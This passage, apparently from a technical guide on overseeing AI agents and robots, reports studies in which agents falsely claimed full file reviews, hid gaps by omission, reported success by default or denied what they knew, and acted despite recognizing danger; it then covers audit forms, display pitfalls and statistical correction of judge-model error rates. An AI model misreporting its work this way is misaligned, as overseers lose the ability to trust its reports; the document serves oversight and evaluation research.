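| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok made the fewest explicit false claims of the four, but it left out the gap in more than half its runs, and 62 of its 100 reports misled the reader. An overseer who looked only for false sentences would consider it the most reliable. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also misled by omission.

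Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. Unread files probably explain much of that difference, so the false claim itself may not have caused it. But the claim left readers unaware that the remaining files still needed checking. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files read, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

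The same problem could arise if an overseer asked a robot to inspect 20 connectors and it photographed only 17. The robot might still report "all connectors inspected", and all 20 might even be sound. The overseer can find the gap by matching the photographs to the list of connectors, without judging what the photographs show.

### Mistaken belief, default phrasing and knowing misstatement

Suppose the robot reports that the connector is fully seated when it is 3 mm short. This may be a **mistaken belief**, if the robot estimates the depth at 12 mm and its report matches that estimate. It may be **default phrasing**, if the robot ends almost every attempt by reporting success, regardless of its readings. Or it may be a **knowing misstatement**, if the robot has concluded that the connector slipped and reports success anyway.

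The remedy depends on why the report is wrong. A touch sensor might correct a mistaken belief, and a stricter report form might prevent default phrasing. Neither would be enough if the agent misreports what it has worked out, so the overseer would then have to rely on outside checks.

Comparing the claim with the outcome can't distinguish between these explanations. *CodeActionBench* makes only that comparison, and Chen and colleagues state that their failure labels don't identify a single internal cause. Their feedback experiment helps a little, because when better feedback improves a model's reports, the earlier errors probably came at least partly from not knowing the state.

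Some agent designs in AppWorld wrote "success" whenever they finished, which is a clear example of default phrasing. The agents that Advani kept in the analysis sometimes wrote "fail", so their reported status was not completely automatic. It is still unclear whether a particular false claim came from a mistaken belief.

In the file reviews, a lack of evidence is a less likely explanation for the false claims, because the agent's own record showed which files it had read. But the agent could have written "I reviewed all the files" out of habit, without checking that record. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined a false claim without reference to intent, which makes their count easier to verify but leaves open whether the agent consulted its record.

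The office scenario gives the most direct evidence of misstatement among the robot experiments, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the denial with what the model knew or suspected. That comparison usually requires access to the model's reasoning or other output from before the report.

Alt used this kind of evidence to study unsafe actions. A language model read the text that each agent had produced before acting and judged whether the agent had identified the danger. In the chat version, agents had identified the danger and gone ahead anyway in 73% of unsafe episodes. When the agent controlled a robot step by step, the figure was 55%, and in 32% the text didn't mention the danger at all. Those agents may have missed it, or they may have noticed it without writing it down. The language model also had less text to read in these episodes, which may explain part of the difference between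 the two versions.

An overseer could run a similar test on the connector robot by asking it to write reports from recorded attempts whose outcomes are known. For a slipped plug, one version of the record would leave out the touch reading and another would state explicitly that the plug slid back 3 mm. If the robot reports full insertion only when the reading is missing, it is probably mistaken about what happened. If it reports full insertion in both versions, the overseer can ask separately how far the plug slipped. A correct answer would show that the robot could use the reading and that its report contradicted information it had. It wouldn't prove that the robot intended to mislead, since default phrasing could produce the same contradiction.

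### A procedure for using the agent's evidence

The overseer should begin by replacing the general claim "task complete" with one claim for each condition in the success criterion. The robot then has to cite the observation behind each claim, including the sensor, the time and the reading. For the connector, the form might look like this:

| Claim | Observation to cite | Entry if there is none |
|---|---|---|
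| The plug is within 2 mm of the end of the socket | Finger travel and slip at the moment of release | Not verified |
| It stayed there for three seconds after release | Images from the whole three seconds | Not verified |
| Neither part has a bent contact, a crack or a broken solder joint | An electrical test and an inspection | Not verified |

The "not verified" option is important because the robot often has no sensor that could support a claim. None of its sensors can detect a bent contact inside the housing, for example, so a form with only "yes" and "no" would force it to guess. The overseer should treat "not verified" as a request for another check, not as a failure. In the file reviews, agents disclosed the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete runs, which suggests that models can admit such gaps but often don't. Requiring an entry for each claim might make them do so more often, although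 none of these studies tested a form like this one.

The evidence an agent cites also needs checking. A program can confirm that a cited image exists, that the camera took it after the gripper let go, and that the reading in the report matches the one in the data. These checks catch invented evidence and copying errors, but they don't catch a real image that fails to support the claim, so a person or a separate judge model has to look at some of the images. Advani's results suggest that the judge should not rely on the agent's description of them.

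The overseer should keep the raw data at least until the outside check is complete, and longer for a random sample of attempts. For the connector, the raw data include the images and the touch, force and encoder readings from the whole push. Records that pass through the machine under review can be altered, so the data should go first to storage the overseer controls, as with an outside camera.

Whenever possible, the overseer should query the state directly instead of asking the agent about it. In software, this means reading the database with a separate account. When a robot plugs in a USB connector, the overseer can check whether the computer detects the device. This covers only part of the success criterion, but it doesn't depend on the robot's estimate.

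The overseer should open or test a random sample of the connectors that the robot reported as successful. Checking only the attempts that the robot flagged would miss the false successes. If 5% of the success claims are false, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The overseer should choose the sample after the robot has submitted its reports, so the robot can't treat those attempts differently. It is also worth checking a smaller sample of reported failures and unreported attempts, because some of those plugs may be fully seated.

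## Showing people what only the robot can sense

The raw data an overseer keeps from the connector task are mostly numbers. A wrist sensor that measures force in three directions 1,000 times a second produces 30,000 numbers during a ten-second push, too many for a person to find a problem by reading them. Software can turn them into pictures, graphs or words. Each conversion makes some things easier to notice and discards others, so the overseer needs to know what a display leaves out before relying on it.

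### What common displays leave out

A **false-colour depth map** gives each pixel a colour according to its distance from the camera. If 256 colours cover distances from 0.5 to 1.5 m, each colour spans:

1,000 mm / 256 ≈ 3.9 mm

When the colours of a depth map cover a wide range of distances, a plug that is 3 mm short can have the same colour as one that is fully seated. If the colours cover only the 40 mm around the socket, each one spans about 0.16 mm, but the camera's random errors also show up as patches of colour. Printing the camera's typical error beside the colour scale helps the overseer avoid mistaking these patches for real gaps. Pixels with no depth reading need their own colour, because they would look like a measured surface if they were filled in with estimated values.

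A **force plot** beside the video can hide short events. Suppose the video has 25 frames a second and the software averages the 40 force readings that belong to each frame. If two of those readings are 100 N and the other 38 are 10 N, the plot shows:

(2 × 100 + 38 × 10) / 40 = 14.5 N

Plotting the highest and lowest readings for each frame would preserve the spike. A plot of total force also doesn't show direction, so a 20 N push into the socket looks the same as a 20 N push against its side. If the clocks differ by 80 ms, the spike appears two frames too early or too late, and the overseer may attribute it to the wrong movement.

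Other displays have similar gaps:

| Display | How the software makes it | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal image | Converts infrared radiation into temperatures, then colours | Whether the object emitted the radiation or reflected it, which matters for shiny metal |
| Coloured joints | Estimates each joint's load from its motor current | The direction of the load, and how much of it is friction in the gears |
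| Object overlay | Draws the robot's estimated object positions on the video | The uncertainty of the estimate, and much of the depth |
| Replay from another viewpoint | Builds a 3D model from the recorded data and redraws it | The difference between measured surfaces and those the software filled in |

A replay from the side can make a gap easier to see if the depth camera measured both edges of the gap. But it can't show the back of a plug that the camera recorded only from the front, so the overseer needs a real second view to see that.

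### Separating measurements from conclusions

A depth map shows processed measurements, whereas an outline of the plug drawn at the robot's estimated position shows what the robot has inferred. The estimate assumes that the plug hasn't slipped, so if the plug has slid back 3 mm, the outline still shows it as fully seated.

The overlay makes errors easier to notice because the overseer can compare it with the video underneath. If the outline is 3 mm away from the visible edge of the plug, either the state estimate or the camera's calibration is wrong. If the gripper covers the plug, the overseer has nothing to compare the outline with, but the display may still look like a view through the robot's fingers.

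The camera's angle matters too. If the camera looks straight into the socket from 600 mm away, moving a 12 mm wide plug 3 mm deeper makes it look 0.5% smaller, as if it were 0.06 mm narrower. So the outline will seem to fit the video at either depth.

The Cruise collision shows why an overseer needs both a drawing of the software's estimate and the camera video. The drawing would have put the pedestrian beside the car, while the left-side camera's video showed her legs as the car dragged her.

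The overseer can draw estimates on the video with dashed lines and measurements with solid ones, so that viewers can tell them apart. As with the robot's logs, viewers should give a first verdict on the plain video before they see this overlay. The overlay can include a margin of error, but the margin may rest on the same mistaken assumption as the estimate.

Labels on an overlay can also be wrong. MIT News' *How Do You Teach a Robot It Might Be Wrong?* describes a 2026 system that compares descriptions of an object from different viewpoints to make the robot's description more accurate. A display could mark an object as doubtful when the descriptions conflict. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a label is right, since one camera can make the same mistake from several positions.

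### Changing the picture to correct the viewer

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) went further than adding an overlay and used software to change what people saw so that their beliefs would be more accurate. For example, people playing a lunar landing game tend to land at an unsafe angle, possibly because they underestimate the lander's tilt. If a player perceives only 80% of the displayed tilt, the software can show a 10° tilt as 12.5° so that the player perceives it as 10°.

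The method has three steps. An automated assistant first estimates the state from the real observations. It then uses a model of the user to predict what the user would believe after seeing each possible display. Finally, it chooses the display that minimizes:

D(assistant's belief ‖ user's predicted belief)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two beliefs match.

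The assistant can learn its model of the user from the user's actions. After each attempt, the user tells the assistant what they were trying to do, and the assistant looks for beliefs that would have made their actions sensible. For instance, if a player keeps correcting the lander's tilt too late, the assistant can infer that the player perceives less tilt than there is.

Twelve people, 11 of them men, tried the method on four tasks:

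| Task | Difficulty for the user | What the assistant changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Only one row of pixels appeared at a time | The order of the rows | 74.2% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a random order |
| Driving game | The video repeatedly froze | Replaced frozen frames with predicted ones | Better driving |
| Finding a goal on a grid | Some landmarks were missing from the user's map | Mentioned only distinctive landmarks on the map | Faster progress |
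| Lunar landing game | Tilt was hard to judge | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Less tilt |

All four improvements were statistically significant. In the grid and landing tasks, however, participants always used the final version of the assistant last, so practice may explain part of the gain. Reddy and colleagues think a large practice effect is unlikely because performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

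They couldn't measure what the participants believed, so they also tested the method on simulated users. In one simulated house, the share of users who reached their goal rose from 73% to 100%. The probability they typically gave to their true position and orientation rose from about 18% to 49%. The assistant had an exact model of how these simulated users formed beliefs, which it wouldn't have for a person.

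The method brings the user's belief closer to the assistant's belief, which may be wrong. Reddy and colleagues point out that an imperfect assistant can still help if its estimate is better than the user's. That standard is reasonable for helping someone steer but too weak for an overseer who must catch the robot's mistakes.

Suppose a robot misjudges 50 of 1,000 insertions, and an overseer watching the original video misjudges 100. If their errors are independent, the overseer will catch 45 of the robot's 50 mistakes but also dispute 95 of its correct verdicts. A display that makes the overseer agree with the robot every time cuts the overseer's errors from 100 to 50, but the overseer then catches none of the robot's mistakes.

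An altered display may also look trustworthy when it is wrong. In the driving game, users reported shorter delays and a greater sense of control, although the frames they saw during those delays were predictions. If the same method replaced a frozen view of the connector, it could show the plug reaching the end of the socket when it had jammed. An overseer should therefore judge success from the original recording, with any missing frames left blank.

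### Describing touch in words

The form of a measurement also affects how well a machine can use it. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot with different kinds of sensor information. Each row below covers 100 attempts, 20 at each of five tasks.

| Information given to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
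| Touch data without camera images | 16% |
| Camera images and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces described in text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch images and text | 48% |

The text gave the measured force along three axes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these values were easier for the model to interpret than touch images, which don't look like ordinary pictures. In an attempt to insert an HDMI plug, the model interpreted rising vertical forces as a sign that the plug was blocked. It corrected the plug's position and continued after the forces fell.

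The text left out how the force was distributed across the touch sensor. That detail evidently mattered less in these tasks than having the forces stated clearly, but it could matter more when the overseer needs to know which edge of a plug is touching the socket.

The researchers also tested several ways of presenting depth, with 40 attempts for each. The model succeeded in 19 attempts with camera images alone, 27 with a depth map as well, and 24 when, instead of the depth map, it could ask for the exact 3D position of any point in the image. With so few attempts, none of these differences is statistically significant. The depth maps also came directly from the simulator, without the holes and errors of a real depth camera. A possible drawback of the point tool is that the model had to know which points to ask about. A person who has to click on a depth map to read a distance has the same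 problem.

These results concern how well one model controls a robot, and people may find pictures easier to use than the model did. An overseer could test this by giving one group of reviewers force plots, another touch images and a third written descriptions of the same attempts, then opening the connectors to see which group judged the attempts most accurately.

### Touch readings generated from camera images

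Software can also produce touch readings without a touch sensor. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot's camera images, joint positions and touch readings together, and trained a model to predict the touch readings from the images and joint positions. They then replaced the sensor with a dummy finger and gave the robot's control program the predicted readings instead.

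Adding predicted forces to the camera and joint data made the robot much better at some tasks. It tightened a light bulb in 13 of 15 attempts, up from 4, and inserted a belt in 6 of 15, up from 1.

The gain depended on what the camera showed. In another task, the robot had to sort golf balls from ping-pong balls using predicted touch images, which could show a golf ball's dimples. The surface texture was hard to see from the front camera, and successes rose only from 4 to 5 out of 15. The wrist camera showed more of the texture, and successes rose from 5 to 11. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method makes faint visual clues easier for the robot to use but doesn't recover information that the camera images lack.

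A predicted touch reading is therefore not an independent check on the camera. The model can't distinguish a sound connector from a damaged one if its input is the same for both. Its predictions for the two may differ because its output is partly random, but that difference doesn't show which connector is damaged.

The predicted touch images can still look convincing, and in simulation they closely resembled the real ones. An overseer who sees one beside a video of the plug may assume that a second sensor has confirmed the insertion. The display should label the image as generated and identify the camera that supplied its input.

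### Remote assistants who rely on a car's cameras

Driverless car companies employ people to help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) lists what its assistants can see: live video from the car's outside cameras, a 3D drawing of what the car perceives, and recent footage they can rewind. The drawing shows the software's conclusions and the video lets an assistant check them, but both come from the car.

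The car also decides when to ask for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants answer specific requests and don't monitor the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If a car misjudges a situation but its software doesn't flag any uncertainty, an assistant may never see it.

Assistants can also give wrong answers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, describes a case from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was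 in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no collision.

In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't say what the assistant could see. The video may have been unclear or out of date, or the assistant may have misread a clear picture. Normal delay probably doesn't explain the mistake, because Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and the car had already stopped for the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so being at the scene didn't ensure that drivers stopped.

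Waymo says that its cars can reject an assistant's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that examined seven companies in 2026, describes similar assurances from all seven and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. The doubt is justified, because a car that asks whether a bus's signals are active is presumably uncertain about them and may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

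Other Waymo cars had passed school buses for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced earlier cases to software that could decide a stopped car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, about two months before the Austin case. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after November 2025.

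The public evidence doesn't show how many of those incidents involved a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often assistants intervene, so no outsider can calculate how often the assistants' answers are wrong. In the Austin case, at least, the bus's own cameras provided evidence that didn't depend on the car. Some of those cameras are on the stop arms and photograph vehicles that fail to stop.

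## Turning imperfect checks into a verdict and a success rate

For each connector, the overseer may have the robot's report and the verdict of a program that analyzes an outside camera's footage. Either can be wrong. If the overseer knows how often each one errs, a short calculation gives the probability that the attempt succeeded.

### The probability that one attempt succeeded

Suppose 70% of attempts succeed. The robot reports success after 98% of its successes and 60% of its failures. The camera check accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. Bayes' rule divides the successes that produce a given report by all the attempts that produce it. After the robot's report alone:

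P(success) = (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.686 / 0.866 = 79%

The report raises the probability only from 70% to 79%, because the robot so often reports success after a failure. If the camera check also accepts the attempt, and the two make their errors independently, their rates multiply:

P(success) = (0.70 × 0.98 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.20) = 95%

Now suppose that every failure the camera check accepts is one the robot also reports as a success. Both then accept 20% of failures instead of 12%:

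P(success) = (0.70 × 0.98 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 92%

The camera check alone would also have given 92%, so the robot's agreement adds nothing. The table shows all four combinations of verdicts, assuming in both cases that errors on successful attempts are independent.

| Robot's report | Camera check | P(success), independent errors | P(success), shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
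| Success | Accepts | 95% | 92% |
| Success | Rejects | 19% | 22% |
| Failure | Accepts | 36% | 100% |
| Failure | Rejects | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Shared errors matter most in the third row. If the robot also accepts every failure that the camera check accepts, an attempt that only the camera check accepts must be one of the few successes that the robot wrongly rejects.

To find out which column is closer to the truth, the overseer can collect 100 known failures and look at the 20 or so that the camera check accepts. The robot would have reported success on about 12 of them if the errors are independent, and on all 20 if they are fully shared. Real checks often fall in between. For example, the errors of FailBench's judge models overlapped about twice as much as chance would predict.

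The probability that an accepted attempt succeeded also depends on the starting rate. If a new batch of plugs is harder to insert and only 30% of attempts succeed, an attempt that both checks accept has a 77% probability of success instead of 95%, even with independent errors. The overseer should estimate the starting rate from opened connectors, because an estimate based on the robot's own reports would be too high.

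### Choosing between accepting, rejecting and testing again

Let p be the probability of success, F the cost of a false success, M the cost of a missed success and T the cost of a further test that settles the question. The average costs are:

- accept: (1 − p) × F
- reject: p × M
- test: T

The overseer should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a faulty connector that reaches a customer costs $50, scrapping a good one costs $20, and an electrical test with an inspection costs $3. The overseer should then accept the connector if the probability that it is good is above 94%, reject it if the probability is below 15%, and test it otherwise.

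If both checks accept and their errors are independent, accepting the part costs $2.62 on average, so the $3 test isn't worth running. If their errors are shared, accepting costs $4.22 and the test is worthwhile. When the robot reports success but the camera check rejects, rejecting the part costs $3.85 with independent errors, so the overseer should test. When both checks reject, scrapping the part costs $0.14 on average.

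If the further test can also be wrong, the decision to use it should account for the average harm from the errors that remain, as well as the resources needed to run it. For a second program that watches the same video, that harm may far outweigh those resources.

A disagreement can also mean that the comparison itself is faulty. One case seldom reveals the cause, but a pattern over many attempts often does.

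| Pattern | What to suspect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The sources disagree only while the arm is moving | The clock | Compare readings after the plug is at rest |
| A verdict fits the previous or next attempt better | The record-keeping | Match attempt numbers and start times |
| The disagreements began on one day, or always go in one direction | A sensor | Measure plugs at known depths with each sensor |
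| Both sources measure nearly the same gap but give different verdicts | The criterion | Compare the tolerances and the moment of measurement |

The overseer should look at the pattern before blaming a sensor, to avoid the mistake that Schiaparelli's designers made with the radar.

### CoreSense

Software can apply a similar rule. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026) describes a program that reviews the evidence for a robot's next action and returns one of four decisions: proceed, observe again, abstain, or refer the case to someone else. It checks whether each piece of evidence concerns the right task and object, how direct its source is, whether it is still current, and whether it contradicts other evidence. A model's conclusion can't override a conflicting direct observation. The program observes again when evidence is old or incomplete, and abstains or refers the case when a serious conflict remains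 unresolved.

Li first tested the rules on 60 constructed cases based on a cable-handling task. Without the conflict check, the system proceeded in 10 of the 50 cases where it should have held back. With the check, it held back in all 50 and still proceeded in the 10 normal cases. On 80 cases from a public collection of real robot recordings, the check reduced wrong decisions to proceed from 16 out of 40 to none. However, the program received written labels that already identified the problems, and Li had planted false "normal" claims in 20 of the cases. These tests show that the rules work as written when the evidence is good.

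The results were much worse when a vision-language model had to judge the video. On 40 recordings, the model recognised 12 of 20 faulty attempts and 10 of 20 normal ones. The program blocked all 40 attempts, including the 20 normal ones. A version that could use a second camera view blocked only 12 normal attempts but let 6 faulty ones through. Li then used 40 other recordings to choose a stricter confidence threshold, and with it the program again blocked every attempt.

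Measurements from a robot's motors gave a better balance for one kind of fault, emergency stops. The program let no faulty cases proceed and blocked 36% of normal ones. For lost grips, which are more like the slipped plug, it let 17% of faulty cases proceed and blocked 70% of normal ones.

In a simulation with several sensors, the program allowed all 200 safe attempts and 14 of 300 faulty ones. Li designed both the system and its main tests, and the system did not control a physical robot in any test. The results support withholding approval when sources conflict, but the rule is useful only if at least one source can reliably recognise a good attempt.

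### Correcting a reported success rate

When the overseer wants a success rate instead of a verdict on each attempt, the errors partly cancel, because a false success raises the reported rate and a missed success lowers it. The reported rate is exact only if the two kinds of error happen to be equal in number.

Suppose a judge model reports that 72% of attempts succeeded, and earlier tests found that it judges 95% of successes and 60% of failures correctly. If the true success rate is θ, the reported rate contains the successes it recognised and the failures it wrongly accepted:

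reported rate = 0.95 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (reported rate + share of failures judged correctly − 1) / (share of successes judged correctly + share of failures judged correctly − 1)

θ = (0.72 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.55 = 58%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when the raw rate is too high and when it is too low. For this judge model, the raw rate is too high if the robot's true success rate is below 89% and too low if it is above. For the GPT-5 judge in *OSCAR*, which recognised 66% of successes and 90% of failures, that threshold is only 23%. A robot that succeeded 80% of the time would get a reported rate of about 55%. *OSCAR* measured those error rates on real video but used the judge on generated video, where they may differ.

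The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates from a limited number of known cases. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the 72% comes from 1,000 attempts and the error rates from 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the corrected rate is 58%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The raw rate has a margin of only 3 points, but the check's errors bias it. Recording a million more attempts would reduce the corrected margin only to about 9 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from having just 200 known cases.

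The denominator of the formula, 0.55 here, is called **Youden's J**. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. A balanced accuracy of 0.60, the best any model achieved on FailBench's contact-heavy assembly, corresponds to a J of 0.20, so the correction would magnify errors fivefold.

The formula can even give an impossible result, such as 104% if the judge model above reported 97%. A small excess over 100% can be due to chance, but a large one means the assumed error rates are wrong for these attempts. A report of no failures is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have made no mistakes or the judge may be unable to detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models that review transactions by software agents, points out that a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate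 without independent human data.

### When error rates don't carry over

Measuring a judge's error rates takes work. Lee and colleagues show that the rates can be measured once and reused if the judge's errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. The cases with known outcomes used to measure them could then be half failures, even if the robot fails only 10% of the time.

Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition often fails. Fiedler had judge models mark two language models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

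The same thing could happen with robots. Suppose robots A and B both succeed 70% of the time, and the judge model recognises 95% of successes by either robot. A tends to drop the plug, and the judge accepts 20% of its failures. B tends to stop just before finishing, and the judge accepts 40% of its failures. The reported success rates are 72.5% for A and 78.5% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 78% for B, so B seems 8 points better although the two are equal. The overseer therefore needs attempts with known outcomes from each robot, at least until the error rates prove similar.

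Attempts from the same session also tend to resemble one another, which makes the usual margins of error too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with this problem in a comparison of reviews of scientific papers by repeatedly resampling whole papers, instead of individual pairs of comments, to calculate the margin for its corrected rate. An overseer can resample whole sessions in the same way.

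### Estimating error rates without a reference measurement

When nobody can open the connectors, the **Hui–Walter method** from medical statistics can estimate the error rates of two checks from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements.

Suppose both checks judge every attempt in a batch. Each attempt falls into one of four groups: both accept, only the robot accepts, only the camera check accepts, or both reject. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are separate facts. Let θ be the batch's success rate, s₁ and s₂ the shares of successes that the two checks accept, and a₁ and a₂ the shares of failures that they accept. If the errors are independent, the first group's share is:

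P(both accept) = θ × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − θ) × a₁ × a₂

The other groups have similar equations. One batch gives three equations with five unknowns, which is too few equations to solve for them all. If the checks' error rates stay the same, a second batch with a different success rate adds three equations but only one unknown, making six of each. Slote and Lee (2024) use this count in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, which applies the method to computer classifiers. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of COVID-19 tests, uses three groups of people.

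| Data | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, independent errors | 3 | 5 |
| Two batches, independent errors | 6 | 6 |
| Three batches, independent errors | 9 | 7 |
| Two batches, dependent errors | 6 | 8 |

With six equations and six unknowns, there are usually two solutions, one of which swaps successes and failures. The overseer can discard the swapped solution by assuming the checks are better than guessing.

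Dependent errors add two unknowns: how often the checks err together on successes, and how often on failures. Adding more batches doesn't solve this. Three batches give nine equations in nine unknowns but still no unique solution, because every batch mixes the same two patterns of check results, one for successes and one for failures, and more mixtures don't reveal the separate patterns.

If the overseer assumes independence anyway, the answer can be wrong without any sign of trouble. Take the robot and camera check from the start of this section, and suppose that both accept 16% of failures, halfway between independent and fully shared errors. One batch has a true success rate of 90% and the other 50%. The method then gives:

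| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier batch | 90% | 91% |
| Success rate, harder batch | 50% | 56% |
| Failures that the robot accepts | 60% | 55% |
| Failures that the camera check accepts | 20% | 9% |

The estimates fit all six equations perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the data. The method counts the shared mistakes as correct verdicts, which makes both checks look better than they are. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same bias in veterinary tests. Its remedy alternates between estimating the dependence between the tests and their accuracy, but it needs reasonable starting values for both.

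The assumption that error rates stay the same is also doubtful for connectors. The smaller plugs in the second batch are harder to insert, which lowers the success rate, and harder to see, which could change the check's error rates.

Checking some cases with a reference test helps more than adding assumptions. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of cattle tests, finds that the method needs large samples and that a pilot study with a reference test improves its precision. For the overseer, this means opening at least some connectors. The reference also needs to be accurate. In a simulation with five medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) found that treating an imperfect reference test as perfect seriously biased the estimates for the other tests.

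### Prediction-powered inference

If the overseer can open a random sample of connectors, there is no need to assume anything about the judge model's error rates. **Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts with the judge's average verdict on all attempts. It then adds the average difference between the true outcome and the judge's verdict in the audited sample:

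estimate = judge's average on all attempts + average of (true outcome − judge's verdict) in the sample

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A false success therefore contributes −1, a missed success +1 and a correct verdict 0.

Suppose the judge model accepts 72% of 10,000 attempts. The overseer opens 300 connectors at random and finds 185 successes. In this sample the judge had accepted 46 failures and rejected 9 successes, so the estimate is:

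0.72 + (9 − 46) / 300 = 0.72 − 0.123 = 59.7%

The audit alone would have given 185 out of 300, or 61.7%. The judge had accepted 74% of the sample but only 72% of all attempts, which suggests that the sample contained a few too many successes. The method therefore adjusts the estimate downwards.

It also reduces the margin of error from 5.5 percentage points to 4.7. An audit without the judge model would have needed about 400 connectors to be as precise. The improvement is modest because this judge makes many mistakes. With a nearly perfect judge, almost all the differences would be zero and the margin would be much smaller.

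A bad enough judge makes the estimate less precise than the audit alone. If the judge model accepted 95% of successes and 75% of failures (a balanced accuracy of 0.60), the margin would be about 4% wider. A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this risk by weighting the judge's verdicts between 0 and 1 according to how informative they are. With the better judge in the example, a weight of about 0.66 reduces the margin to 4.4 points.

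*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains the method's conditions. The audited attempts must represent the rest. If staff open only the connectors that haven't shipped yet, and those are more likely to be doubtful, both this method and a plain audit will give the wrong rate. The overseer also must not train or adjust the judge model on the audited attempts, because the model would then make fewer errors on them than on the others and the correction would be too small.

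### Combining simulators with real trials

A simulator can replace the judge model. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They ran a robot on real objects and repeated those trials in a simulator with 3D models of the same objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object, and measured the difference between the real and simulated scores. Then they ran many more simulated trials and used that difference to correct the average simulated score.

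The researchers took a control program that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. It would have taken over 25% more effort to match that width without simulation, by the researchers' measure of trials saved. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

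For π0, another control program, the correlation was 0.59 when objects started in any of four positions, and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the fourth position, which was harder than the others, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. The simulator could predict that attempts from the fourth position would fail more often, but not which attempts from the other three would fail.

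The researchers ran up to 50,000 simulations, but the interval stopped shrinking once the remaining uncertainty came from the differences measured in the 60 real trials. The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. In these experiments the match was only approximate, because the extra objects came from a separate collection that the researchers had filtered for similar objects. An overseer should run a few dozen paired trials before building a large simulation of the connector task, because the results of a simulator that models contact badly may not correlate usefully with the real insertions.

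### Planning the audit

A purely random audit is simple, but it mostly examines attempts that both checks judged correctly. The overseer can learn more from the same number of connectors by opening more of those on which the checks disagree. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) develops this idea, concentrating the audit on cases where a model is uncertain while still giving valid confidence intervals.

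The overseer must then reweight the results. With independent errors, the robot and the camera check from the start of this section agree on 78.4% of attempts and disagree on 21.6%. Suppose the overseer opens 200 connectors from each group and finds 166 successes where the checks agreed and 44 where they disagreed. The plain average is 210 out of 400, or 53%. Weighting each group by its actual share gives the right answer:

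0.784 × (166 / 200) + 0.216 × (44 / 200) = 70%

Every attempt needs some chance of being audited, including those that both checks accept. If the overseer audited only disagreements, the audit would miss every false success that both checks accepted. Per 1,000 attempts, there would be 36 of these if the checks' errors were independent and 60 if they were shared.

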